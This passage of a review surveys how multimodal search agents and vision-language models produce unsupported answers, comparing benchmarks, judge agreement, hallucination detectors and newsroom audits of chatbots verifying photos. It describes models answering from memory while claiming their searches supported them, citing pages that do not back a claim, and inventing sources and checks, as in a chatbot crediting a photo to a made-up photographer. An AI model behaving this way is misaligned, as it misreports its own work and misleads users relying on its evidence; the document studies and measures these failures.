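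| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Modality shortcut | The model answers without making enough use of the image | It assumes that the question is about a famous bridge and answers for Sydney |
| Phantom grounding | The model cites a retrieved source that doesn't support the claim | It cites a page on Newcastle's restaurants for the date |
| Wrong evidence, right answer | The answer is correct, but some evidence or reasoning behind it is false | It answers 1928 after misreading another bridge's date as 1928 |
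| Over-retrieval laundering | The model searches repeatedly without success, then answers from memory as if the searches had supplied the answer | It makes six fruitless searches and answers "1928, according to my research" |
| Cross-modal contradiction | The model follows a retrieved text that conflicts with the image | It accepts a caption naming the Sydney bridge, although the Gateshead concert hall is visible |
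| Provenance hallucination | The model invents a source, date or web address | It cites a council report that appears in none of the tool results |

A run can have more than one of these failures, and a run with a wrong answer can have them too.

The team ran four models on 200 tasks from an existing benchmark, MMSearch-Plus, for a total of 800 runs. All the models had the same instructions and tools, including web search, image search, page reading and cropping, with a limit of ten tool calls per run. In 194 runs, the model reached the limit without answering. Another 34 runs crashed and 4 ended in a refusal, which left 568 with an answer to assess.

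A judge model marked each answer as correct or not ($c$) and recorded whether each failure was present ($f_1$ to $f_6$). A run counted as fully supported only if

$$c = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad f_1 = f_2 = \dots = f_6 = 0.$$

The table gives percentages, except for the two columns that count runs. The last column follows from the percentages.

| Model | Runs with an answer | Accuracy, all 200 runs | Accuracy, runs with an answer | Correct and fully supported | Correct runs with a failure |
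|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 124 | 39.0 | 61.3 | 54.0 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 136 | 25.0 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 133 | 21.5 | 31.6 | 28.6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 175 | 20.0 | 22.9 | 22.3 | 1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy consistently overestimates reliability. Their definition of reliability adds a condition to accuracy, so reliability can never be the higher of the two. The size of the gap depends on just 16 runs, nine of them from one model. Runs that never produced an answer have a larger effect than this gap, reducing Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 61.3% to 39.0%.

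The models also failed in different ways. Three of the four models mostly had problems after retrieval, such as citing pages that didn't support the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the fewest of these problems but the most modality shortcuts. It often identified the image by sight and answered without a reverse image search, which finds web pages that contain the same or a similar picture.

### Taking away the tool or the image

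Wu and colleagues ran the models with and without reverse image search. Among runs with an answer, the tool raised accuracy from 19.6% to 36.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 12.7% to 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 8.6% to 22.5% for GPT-4o. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved only from 56.5% to 61.3%, which could be due to chance with about 124 runs.

The tool also changed how often the judge recorded certain failures. In Claude's runs, over-retrieval laundering fell by 35 points, presumably because the model had found something to base its answer on. Phantom grounding rose by 17 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19 for GPT-4o, perhaps because a model that retrieves more pages has more opportunities to cite the wrong one.

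In a separate test, the researchers replaced the image with a blank white one and repeated 208 runs that had produced a correct answer. Only 2 were still correct, both from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and in both cases the question itself contained enough information to answer it. Answers can vary between identical runs, but that variation can't plausibly explain the loss of 206 correct answers.

This result differs sharply from those on multiple-choice benchmarks, where models keep much of their accuracy without images. The search questions need open-ended answers about specific things, which are hard to guess. The test doesn't show what the models did instead of answering correctly, since reporting a blank image and inventing a landmark would both count as incorrect.

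### How far the judges agree

Two other judge models, one from the same model family as the original judge and one from a different family, assessed the same 100 trajectories. The judge from the different family agreed well with the original on whether answers were correct, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.817. On modality shortcuts, their agreement was barely above chance, with a kappa of 0.031, and they gave the same verdict on only 25 of the 100 trajectories.

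Disagreement that large means the judges applied different standards. For a kappa of 0.031 and an agreement of 25%, one judge must have reported a shortcut in at least about 77 of the runs and the other in at most about 23. The definition of a shortcut makes such disagreement likely because it includes runs in which the model makes no image-related tool calls, even though a vision-language model already has the photograph in its input. A model that recognises the Tyne Bridge in the photograph has used the image, even if it never crops the image or searches with it.

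The blank-image test supports this objection. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 73 of its 75 correct answers when the image was blank, so nearly all of them depended on the image. A shortcut label on one of those runs can't mean that the image was irrelevant. The label can still be a fair criticism if the model should have confirmed what it recognised, especially when it was wrong.

Agreement on the other failures was mixed. Kappa was 0.467 for cross-modal contradictions, 0.301 for over-retrieval laundering and 0.260 for phantom grounding. The judges hardly ever reported wrong evidence behind a right answer, so they agreed on 99 of 100 runs for that failure. All the judges were models, so even good agreement could reflect shared mistakes.

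The most reliable findings are therefore the ones that depend only on whether answers were correct. Reverse image search helped three of the four models considerably, and almost every correct answer needed the image. Some correct answers probably also had flawed support, but the 7.3-point gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro could be much larger or smaller with another judge. The claim that stronger models shift failures to an earlier stage instead of removing them has even less support, because it rests mainly on one strong model and on the label that the judges disagreed about most.

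Narrower questions should be easier to judge. *VisSearch-Bench* (November 2026) lists the intermediate facts that each search needs to establish and reports how many the agent recovered, separately from whether its final answer was right. For the bridge question, the judge would look for "Tyne Bridge" in the record, which requires much less interpretation than deciding whether the model used the photograph enough. In *WeAgent-MMSearch* (2026), the agent must name the image that supports its answer, and a judge compares that image with the correct one.

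*EVIDENT* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that operate websites. Its judge extracts what is visible in the agent's screenshots, then checks the answer against that evidence. A correct answer that the agent never verified counts as a completed task but fails the grounding test. Such measures aren't yet standard. *OneSearch-VL* (October 2026) notes that benchmarks for multimodal search still mainly report overall answer accuracy.

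The same distinction matters when a system retrieves something from an earlier conversation. In a study of personal agents, also called *MIRAGE*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept an answer as grounded only if it gives both the right value and the right source. An agent that guesses the right number from a chart it can no longer access fails unless it also names the right chart. Pressing agents to use their retrieval tool helped them identify sources in long conversations, provided they used the tool properly, but made results worse once the software had replaced the old conversation with a summary.

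### When the text and the image disagree

Retrieved text can contradict the image. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave models mismatched images and captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked what the image showed or what the caption said. The models often answered from the same source regardless of which one the question was about, and the favoured source varied between models.

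The order of the sources can matter as much as their form. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models two passages, one as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text. The passages supported different wrong answers to a question the model could answer correctly from memory. Among cases in which a model followed the same passage on all three attempts, the table shows the percentage in which it followed the picture, calculated from the published scores for one of the two datasets.

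| Model | Picture first | Text first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90 | 92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51 | 82 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40 | 83 |
| InternVL3-38B | 39 | 92 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | 9 | 7 |

Lee and colleagues describe the preferred form as essentially arbitrary, but there is some pattern on this dataset. Eight of the 13 models changed their preference when the order changed, and seven of those eight favoured whichever passage came last. Claude and LLaVA had stable but opposite preferences.

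These pictures contained only text, so the results don't show whether a model would trust a photograph over a web page. Many other tests use simple captions. One item in *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026) pairs the caption "A basket of fruit on the counter of a bathroom" with an image for which the right answer is "flowers". A real search can return several long pages, and the amount of text may itself affect the outcome. In examples from *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), most models kept to what they already knew when one source contradicted it, but were more likely to follow outside sources when there were more of them.

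In *The Cost of Context*, Jung and Wang (2026) studied cases in which a model reads an image correctly but switches to a wrong answer after receiving a relevant and accurate document. They call this recorruption. In medicine, a model might identify a problem on an X-ray and then overlook it after receiving a report to consult. Retrieval still improved accuracy overall, so an average score would not reveal these cases.

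Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When RAG Hurts*, found the same kind of reversal and proposed that the retrieved text distracts the model from the image. Attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others, give this some support. Adding relevant text reduced the weight on the image by 12% to 41%, depending on the model, and moved some of the remaining weight away from the parts of the image relevant to the question.

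A lower total weight is weak evidence by itself, because attention weights add up to 1 and a longer input leaves less for each part. Jung and Wang therefore also measured how concentrated the attention was within the image. If $a_i$ is image token $i$'s share of the attention on the image and there are $n$ image tokens, the sharpness is

$$S = 1 - \frac{-\sum_i a_i \log a_i}{\log n}.$$

Sharpness is 1 if all the attention is on one token and 0 if it is spread evenly. Adding text also lowered sharpness, which a longer input wouldn't do automatically.

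But sharpness and total weight were about the same for correct and incorrect answers, so something else must determine which answers are wrong. Jung and Wang suggest it is the position of the relevant passage. The models tended to copy from the end of a document, and they were most accurate when the evidence was in its last fifth. On this account, many correct answers with retrieval depend partly on where the evidence happens to be. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to position.

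Changing a model's attention tests the distraction theory better than observing it does. Zhao and colleagues placed the question before and after the retrieved text, then shifted some of the attention that the first copy gave the image to the second copy. This corrected up to 75% of the failures and raised accuracy by as much as 9.2 points on one benchmark. Attention to the image therefore seems to matter, although repeating the question may account for part of the gain.

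A system that always favoured the image, or always the text, would still make avoidable mistakes. A photograph of a bridge is better evidence of its colour than a history page, but the page is better evidence of the year it opened. If the page describes a red bridge and the photograph shows a green one, someone may have repainted the bridge, or the page may be about a different one. The system should check that both are of the same bridge before it uses the date.

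## Detecting unsupported claims without a reference answer

When a user uploads a new photograph and asks about it, no reference answer exists. A program that warns about unsupported claims has to use the photograph, the model's answer and any other information it can get from the model.

Suppose a model describes the photograph of the Tyne Bridge as "A green bridge crosses a river, and a ferry is passing below." The photograph shows the bridge and the river, but no boat. A detector could check the caption against the photograph, ask the model again and look for disagreement, or examine the model's internal values when it wrote "ferry". Each method catches some errors but also raises false alarms, and some of the best-scoring detectors mostly measure how late a word comes in the caption.

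Researchers usually evaluate detectors by their AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen unsupported item than to a randomly chosen supported one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Checking each claim from outside

An outside check starts by splitting the caption into atomic claims: there is a bridge, it is green, it crosses a river, and a ferry is passing below it. A second vision-language model then receives the photograph with one claim at a time and judges whether the image supports it. For claims about objects, an object detector can replace the second model. To check the ferry, it searches the photograph for boats and returns a bounding box and a confidence score for each candidate. If no boat scores above a threshold such as 0.5, the program flags the ferry claim as unsupported.

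An object detector can't check a claim such as "it opened in 1928". A second vision-language model can try to check any claim, but it makes mistakes, as the judge for FACTS Multimodal did even when given a list of reference facts. Some checkers also propose a correction. *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2026) marks the unsupported words, sorts them into six types of error and edits the text.

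Models that locate things in images may return a box for something that isn't there. A 2026 detector of unsupported claims about medical images controls for this. For each reported finding that should be visible, such as a lung nodule, it has a model trained on medical images locate the finding. Then it has the same model search for a counterfactual finding, such as a fracture. For example, if the nodule gets a box with a confidence of 0.8, and the fracture gets a box somewhere else with a confidence of 0.2, the first box is reasonable evidence of a nodule. If the fracture instead gets nearly the same box with a confidence of 0.75, the locating model would probably have put a box there whatever it was searching for. The detector combines the two confidences and the overlap of the boxes into one uncertainty score. It works without access to the internals of the model that wrote the report.

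The control doesn't help if the checker makes the same mistakes as the model it checks. Both may have learned from similar photographs that boats pass under bridges, and may mistake a streak of foam for a ferry. The same problem limits the value of adding a second checker. If two checkers each miss 20% of unsupported claims, only 4% go undetected when their misses are independent, but 20% do when they miss the same claims.

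The evidence suggests that different judge models often miss the same unsupported text. Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026), in *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, had five judge models from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families mark the unsupported text in answers from the SHEEP dataset. Characters flagged by all five judges had been marked by an average of 2.07 of the three human annotators, compared with 0.11 for characters that no judge flagged. But most characters were flagged by none of the judges, and the counts imply that these characters received about 45% of all the annotators' marks, counted by character.

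Some of those marks may be the annotators' mistakes, because annotators often disagreed. Across all the annotated data, 80% to 86% of the marked characters, depending on the language, were marked by only one of the three annotators. When Ehsan and colleagues kept only the text that at least two judges on the committee had flagged, the correlation with the annotators in English was 0.46, against 0.43 for the best single judge. They then added classifiers that use a model's internal values. This brought no overall improvement because, although the method is completely different, the classifiers' errors were too similar to the judges' errors.

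### Asking the model again

A model that is guessing will often give different answers when asked the same question several times. Semantic entropy measures this disagreement. The program samples a number of answers, groups those with the same meaning, and computes

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$.

Suppose the program asks ten times what is passing under the bridge. Five answers describe a ferry, three say that nothing is there, and two describe a rowing boat. The entropy is

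$$-(0.5 \log_2 0.5 + 0.3 \log_2 0.3 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2) \approx 1.49 \text{ bits}.$$

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 3.32 bits if they all differed. Answers are grouped by meaning because "A ferry", "It's a ferry" and "There is a ferry" would otherwise count as three different answers.

This test cannot detect an invention that the model repeats every time. If the model describes a nonexistent ferry in all ten answers, the entropy is 0, the same as for a correct answer that never varies. Answers based on a rule of thumb are likely to be this consistent, so the model that kept answering "hay" would probably have low entropy.

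Retrieval can produce the same false agreement. If the search wrongly returned a page about the Sydney Harbour Bridge, and the program samples ten answers with that page in the prompt, all ten may give 1932. Every sample uses the same search result, so the entropy doesn't show whether the search found the right bridge. A better test would also repeat the search, for instance with different crops of the photograph, and check whether the name of the bridge changes.

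Entropy can also be high when answers are fully supported. A model asked what is in the photograph might mention the bridge, the river or the buildings behind them, and all of these would be correct.

In tests by Tong and colleagues, semantic entropy was a weak detector, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.68 across three models and three sets of questions about images. Asking the model whether its own answer was true worked better in most cases. With Qwen3-VL-8B on the HalLoc-VQA dataset, for example, this method had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for semantic entropy. It was also faster with an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA model, taking about 12 seconds per question, while sampling for semantic entropy took about 26.

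### Attention and the order of words

Someone who runs the model can read its internal values while it generates an answer, which takes very little extra computation. Outside users of closed models usually can't read these values.

The simplest signal is the probability the model assigns to each token. A probability of only 0.2 for "ferry" may mean that the model is uncertain what the image shows, but it may also mean that the probability is split among "ferry", "boat" and "ship", which could all describe the same object. In the same tests by Tong and colleagues, token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.45 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, so in some cases they were no better than guessing.

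Attention weights offer another signal. When the model writes "ferry", it spreads a total weight of 1 over the marker that starts the text, the image, the user's instruction and the caption so far. Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, suspected that a model that relies heavily on the caption so far is inferring the ferry from "bridge" and "river" instead of from the image. Their Prelim Attention Score, developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory, adds up the weight on the caption so far and averages it over the $H$ attention heads in the model's first layer:

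$$\text{PAS}(k) = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \; \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{caption so far}} a_h(k, j).$$

Here $a_h(k, j)$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when the model writes the object word at position $k$. If the score is 0.05 for "bridge" and 0.30 for "ferry", "ferry" is more likely to be a hallucination.

The test used three 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 (LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra) and photographs from two collections with labelled objects, 5,000 from MS-COCO and 5,823 from Pascal VOC. PAS had an average AUROC of 0.850, compared with 0.803 for SVAR, an older score that adds up the attention on the image.

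The score works on these captions, but probably not for the reason Hoang-Xuan and colleagues give. In the first layer, the weight on the user's instruction detected hallucinations almost as well as the weight on the caption so far (0.847 against 0.848 on MS-COCO), and even the weight on the starting marker reached 0.835. If the model's reliance on its own words were what mattered, the other two weights should be less informative. All three could instead depend on how long the caption already is, because as the caption grows, the words already written get more of the weight and everything else gets less.

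According to the laboratory's news release, *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), PAS could eventually support reliability checks in medical imaging, engineering diagrams and remote sensing. So far, the published test covers only whether everyday objects named in a caption are in the photograph.

### HaloProbe's correction

In *HaloProbe*, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of an object's position in the caption. In captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, hallucinated objects tend to come later than correct ones, and attention to the image falls as the caption gets longer. Together, these trends can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. The attention values in the table are made up.

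| Objects | Attention early in the caption | Attention late in the caption | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (80% early, 20% late) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Hallucinated (20% early, 80% late) | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

At either position, the hallucinated objects get slightly more attention to the image than the correct ones, but their average is much lower because most of them come late. Zohrabi and colleagues found this reversal in real captions, where hallucinated objects got at least as much attention as correct ones at most positions.

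Repetition distorts the comparison as well. Models attend to the image more when they first mention an object, and they repeat correct objects more often than hallucinated ones. When Zohrabi and colleagues compared only first mentions at the same position, the difference in attention mostly disappeared.

HaloProbe therefore separates the two sources of information. One classifier uses the model's attention in each layer and head along with its confidence. Its training data contain equal numbers of correct and hallucinated objects for each combination of position and repetition, so it can't succeed by using these alone. It outputs a probability $f$ that the object is correct. A second, smaller classifier uses only position and repetition, with the natural frequencies, and outputs a probability $g$. Bayes' rule combines them:

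$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{f g}{f g + (1 - f)(1 - g)}.$$

Suppose the internal signals for "ferry" give $f = 0.3$. If the word comes late in the caption, where 60% of objects are correct, the probability that "ferry" is correct is $0.18 / (0.18 + 0.28)$, or 39%. If it comes early, where 95% of objects are correct, the same signals give a probability of 89%.

On captions of 500 photographs by LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe had an AUROC of 0.935 and an accuracy of 90.0%. The accuracy is less impressive given that labeling every object correct would score over 84%. The published precision (92.5%) and recall (95.8%) are for identifying correct objects. Combined with the accuracy, they imply that about 16% of the objects were hallucinated, that HaloProbe caught about 60% of those, and that about 74% of the objects it flagged were hallucinated.

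### Training a classifier on more signals

FaithSCAN, the detector by Tong and colleagues, judges a whole answer instead of one object word. It uses each answer token's probability, entropy and internal vector, as well as the image vectors. A small network compresses each type of signal into 64 numbers, weights the types by how useful they appear for that answer, and outputs the probability of a hallucination.

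The detector needs reference answers only for training. A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, labeled each training answer by comparing it with the image and a reference answer. Both contradicted and unverifiable answers counted as hallucinations. For each dataset, the researchers sampled 2,000 answers for training and up to 1,000 for testing. The table gives the AUROC for two of the three models they tested.

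| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy | Asking the model if it is right | Logistic regression | FaithSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, HalLoc-VQA | 0.583 | 0.675 | 0.669 | 0.754 |
| InstructBLIP, HaloQuest | 0.537 | 0.515 | 0.735 | 0.713 |
| InstructBLIP, VQA v2 | 0.565 | 0.703 | 0.710 | 0.752 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, HalLoc-VQA | 0.683 | 0.615 | 0.733 | 0.779 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, HaloQuest | 0.595 | 0.716 | 0.834 | 0.827 |
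| LLaVA-NeXT-8B, VQA v2 | 0.630 | 0.663 | 0.592 | 0.685 |

FaithSCAN was clearly better than semantic entropy in all six rows, but in four of them a simpler method did slightly better than FaithSCAN. On HaloQuest that method was logistic regression, a basic classifier trained on the same data, and on VQA v2 it was one that compares repeated answers. Most of the gain over semantic entropy may therefore come from training on labelled answers rather than from the network's design.

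FaithSCAN should also save time because it needs only one run of the model. For 100 questions, it was faster than semantic entropy with LLaVA-NeXT (about 1,900 seconds compared with 2,640) but slower with InstructBLIP (1,560 seconds compared with 1,390).

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, looked for signs that a model given an image was answering as if it had none. Nobody can observe this directly, so as a proxy they ran each question with and without the image. If both runs gave the same answer in similar words, they labelled the answer given with the image "mirage-like". If the model without the image replied that it couldn't answer, they labelled the answer given with the image "non-mirage-like".

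A classifier could learn to tell these groups apart by topic, so Ben-Levi and colleagues paired the examples. They had GPT-4o-mini rephrase each question four times without changing its meaning, and kept questions for which one version led to a mirage-like answer and another did not. Each pair shares an image and a topic. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal vectors, on Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

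On balanced test sets of up to 100 examples, where guessing gets 50%, the basic probe was right 65% to 75% of the time for Ovis, depending on the benchmark, and 57% to 72% for Qwen. A classifier given only the answer text got 58% to 67% for Ovis and 45% to 59% for Qwen. The internal vectors seem to contain some information that the text lacks, but the margin is small. On MedXpertQA, the probe for Ovis got 68% and the text classifier got 67%.

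Another probe used the difference between the model's internal vectors with and without the image, and was correct up to 97% of the time. That figure is much less informative because the labels depend on what the model wrote without the image. The probe uses vectors from that same run, so it may only be detecting whether the model reported a missing image.

The proxy is also doubtful. A model might give the same answer with and without an image because it guessed correctly without the image and then confirmed the guess by looking. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They hypothesize that a mirage can arise either from the wording of the question or from a false image in the model's internal representation.

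### When the captions change

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) compares seven detectors with one that ignores both the image and the words, scoring each object by its position in the caption divided by the caption's length. The comparison used 5,000 photographs from MS-COCO and six open models. The table gives the AUROC for five of the models and the average over all six. The detector GLSim compares the model's internal vector for a word with those for the image.

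| Model | Objects hallucinated | Token entropy | GLSim | SVAR | PAS | Position alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8% | 0.736 | 0.828 | 0.814 | 0.834 | 0.846 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% | 0.825 | 0.863 | 0.887 | 0.891 | 0.887 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8% | 0.685 | 0.647 | 0.793 | 0.771 | 0.742 |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.3% | 0.658 | 0.792 | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.778 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.1% | 0.673 | 0.802 | 0.762 | 0.749 | 0.727 |
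| Average of six | 21.4% | 0.719 | 0.795 | 0.813 | 0.812 | 0.805 |

Position alone is nearly as good as the best detectors on average, and better than all of them for LLaVA-1.5-13B. On the more recent models, the best detector leads by 3 to 8 points.

Similar scores don't prove that the detectors depend on position, so Chen and colleagues tested this by editing captions. They took objects from the fifth sentence onwards and deleted all the sentences before them, which moved each object to the start. To separate the effect of position from the effect of losing the deleted content, they also made a version that replaced those sentences with neutral filler and left the object where it was. For LLaVA-1.5-13B, they attribute to the change of position 98% of the fall in PAS after deletion, 93% of the fall in SVAR and 67% of the fall in GLSim.

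They also replaced each photograph with a blank grey image but kept the original caption. A detector that uses the image should then do no better than chance, because a blank contains no evidence about which objects were there. Detectors based on token probabilities did fall to chance. PAS and SVAR performed almost as well with the blank as with the photograph, so for this model they hardly depend on the image.

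Models generally describe large, obvious objects first and small ones later, and they make more mistakes about the small ones. When Chen and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, as someone might in an app for blind users, PAS and SVAR performed at nearly chance level. The effect of this prompt varied between models.

HaloProbe could have the same problem in its second classifier, which learns how often objects at each position are correct in ordinary captions. Those frequencies would be wrong for captions that start with small objects, and the detector depends heavily on this information. In a related experiment, Zohrabi and colleagues used HaloProbe to remove or avoid hallucinated objects, and an average of 19.4% of captions still mentioned an absent object. The average rose to 36.1% when they left out position and repetition.

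Internal signals still add some information beyond position. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on all seven detectors plus position, and for LLaVA-1.5-13B its AUROC was 0.89, about 0.06 higher than for position alone. GLSim and other signals that depend more on the image contributed to this improvement, as did token probabilities, which are weak by themselves. PAS and SVAR contributed nothing. It is unknown whether the classifier would work as well if the order of objects changed.

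### Twenty-seven teams on the same answers

Detectors are hard to compare when each paper uses its own models and images. In the SHROOM-Visions 2026 shared task, 27 teams marked the unsupported text in the same SHEEP answers in Chinese, English, French and Italian (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026*). Each system estimated the probability that each character belonged to a hallucination and assigned each marked passage one of five types.

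One score, intersection over union, divides the number of characters that both the system and the annotators marked by the number that either marked. If the annotators mark only "ferry" in the caption and the system marks "a ferry is passing below", the score is $5/24$, or about 0.21, even though the system found the error. Another score is the correlation between the system's probabilities and the share of annotators who marked each character. A stricter version also requires the system to identify the right type of error.

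The best systems averaged 0.51, 0.58 and 0.46 on these three scores across the four languages. The table gives the correlation, without error types, for some of the systems.

| System | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| TÜRKSAT (judge models and trained classifiers) | 0.554 | 0.545 | 0.581 |
| Vroom-Vroom (five judge models) | 0.533 | 0.586 | 0.608 |
| Eye-Be-Am (prompting, no training) | 0.469 | 0.482 | 0.518 |
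| USP (text of the answer, no image) | 0.346 | 0.391 | 0.422 |
| Marks nothing | 0.155 | 0.168 | 0.255 |

A system that marks nothing gets some credit because it is right about answers without errors. More surprisingly, USP scored nearly halfway between that system and the best English system without using the image. Some hallucinations are evidently recognisable from the text alone, as the ferry was from its place in the caption. A detector that learns such patterns may fail on a model that writes differently.

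Vroom-Vroom, the committee by Ehsan and colleagues, came first in French, Italian and Chinese, and TÜRKSAT came first in English. The order is uncertain, because when Vázquez and colleagues recalculated the English ranking on random resamples of the test answers, TÜRKSAT's 95% range was first to tenth place. The ranking also depended on the kind of answer. Rankings on errors written by people correlated with rankings on randomly chosen model answers at 0.58 to 0.91, depending on the language and the score.

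The Vroom-Vroom committee found some types of error more easily than others. Its correlation with annotators was 0.55 for misread text, 0.44 for miscounting and 0.40 for inventions. A checker can compare a misread word with the letters in the image, but to catch an invention such as the ferry, it must establish that the object appears nowhere in the picture.

The systems also left too many answers unmarked. They marked nothing in 31% to 46% of answers, depending on the language, while the annotators marked nothing in only 15.5% to 25.5%. *SpanCalib-VLM* (Abebe and Moslem, 2026) describes a trade-off behind this. Classifiers that label each token give more trustworthy probabilities but miss more errors, whereas models that write out the faulty passages find more errors but are overconfident. The paper's system uses a model of the second kind to propose passages and a classifier to score them.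 It ranked 20th in English, so the combination didn't resolve the problem.

### Rare errors and false alarms

A detector's warnings become less reliable as the model it checks improves. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unsupported claims (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 90% of supported ones (its specificity). Out of 1,000 claims, 5% are unsupported. The detector catches 45 of those 50, but it also flags 95 of the 950 supported claims. That is about two false alarms for every true one, and the share of warnings that are right is

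$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 32\%.$$

The table repeats the calculation for other rates.

| Unsupported claims | True warnings per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 claims | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 234 | 74 | 76% |
| 15% | 135 | 85 | 61% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

The top two rows give roughly the highest and lowest rates of hallucinated objects that Chen and colleagues found in captions by small open models. A detector that looks useful in a test on such models may raise too many false alarms on a better model. The AUROC doesn't reflect this, because it doesn't depend on how common the errors are. HaloProbe's warnings were right about 74% of the time when about 16% of objects were hallucinated. If only 5% were hallucinated, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, its warnings would be right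 about 43% of the time.

False alarms are a bigger problem in long answers. If an answer makes 20 supported claims and the detector has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each one, 88% of such answers will have at least one false alarm. Users who see warnings on nearly every good answer will probably start to ignore the warnings.

A stricter threshold reduces false warnings but misses more unsupported claims. With a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 60%, the detector would raise 30 true warnings and about 10 false ones per 1,000 claims at the 5% rate. Another option is to send the flagged claims to a second detector. If both detectors had 90% sensitivity and specificity, and their errors were unrelated, about 41 true warnings and 10 false ones would remain. This is far better than using either detector alone, but it depends on the errors being unrelated. Ehsan and colleagues'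 judges and probes made similar errors, which suggests that detectors' errors are often related.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does with it. Zohrabi and colleagues had GPT-5 delete the objects that HaloProbe flagged. For Qwen3-VL, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 24.8% to 12.2%, and the F1 score for naming the right objects stayed at 74.6 out of 100. Occasionally deleting an object that is in the image does little harm to a caption. In a chest X-ray report, however, deleting a correctly described nodule could delay treatment, so it would be safer to keep the finding and ask a radiologist to check it.

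## Audits, user studies and case reports from deployed systems

Most evidence about products in everyday use comes from journalists and fact-checkers, who test chatbots on pictures they have already investigated. They know where each picture comes from, so they can tell whether an answer is true. They usually can't tell what the chatbot retrieved or whether it used the image, so their results mainly concern factuality. An audit, in which testers ask a product questions they have chosen, can show that a failure happens, but it is a poor guide to how often ordinary users encounter it. Evidence of harm comes mostly from reports of individual cases.

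### Tracing ten news photographs

*Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) reports a test of seven chatbots by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University. The testers showed each chatbot ten pictures by professional photojournalists and asked whether each picture was real and what its location, date and source were. An answer counted as correct only if it gave the right location, date and photographer. Of 280 answers, 14 (5%) met this standard.

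GPT-5, released just before publication, was right slightly more than a quarter of the time. If each chatbot answered 40 of the 280 queries, GPT-5 gave about 11 of the 14 correct answers, and the other six together gave about 3 correct answers to 240 queries. Because one new model made that much difference in August 2025, the overall 5% accuracy is weak evidence about the products of late 2026.

It isn't a hallucination rate either, because refusals counted as failures, and so did answers with the right city and date but the wrong photographer. The chatbots did best on locations, worse on dates and worst on photographers.

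Most of the chatbots turned the picture into a written description and then searched for that text. The same description can fit many photographs, and an accurate source doesn't help if it is about the wrong event, as with the Tyne Bridge and the page about Sydney. OpenAI's o4-mini-high mistook a kitchen in Morocco damaged by an earthquake in 2023 for one in Ukraine damaged by shelling, because both pictures show a partly collapsed ceiling. Given a picture of the 2024 floods in Valencia, Spain, Grok identified the European architecture and number plate but gave too much weight to a T-shirt reading "Venice Beach" and answered Venice, Italy. When a chatbot got the location wrong, it often got the date and photographer wrong too.

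GPT-5 sometimes seemed to run a real reverse image search and gave URLs of pages that contained the exact picture. That probably explains part of its lead, since reverse image search also helped most of the models Wu and colleagues tested.

All ten photographs were real, but every chatbot called at least one of them AI-generated, and o4-mini-high did so for six. GPT-5 judged a Reuters photograph of destruction in Gaza to be AI-generated partly because its search hadn't found the picture in the news, though a failed search doesn't show that a picture is fake. However, this part of the test included no fakes, so a chatbot that called everything real would have made no mistakes.

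The Tow Center found invented sources but published no count of them. The most elaborate example came from Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, which received a screenshot of a photograph from an earthquake in Myanmar. It credited the picture to "John Smith" at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. It listed as evidence metadata, which the screenshot didn't have, three reverse image searches and a check of US copyright records.

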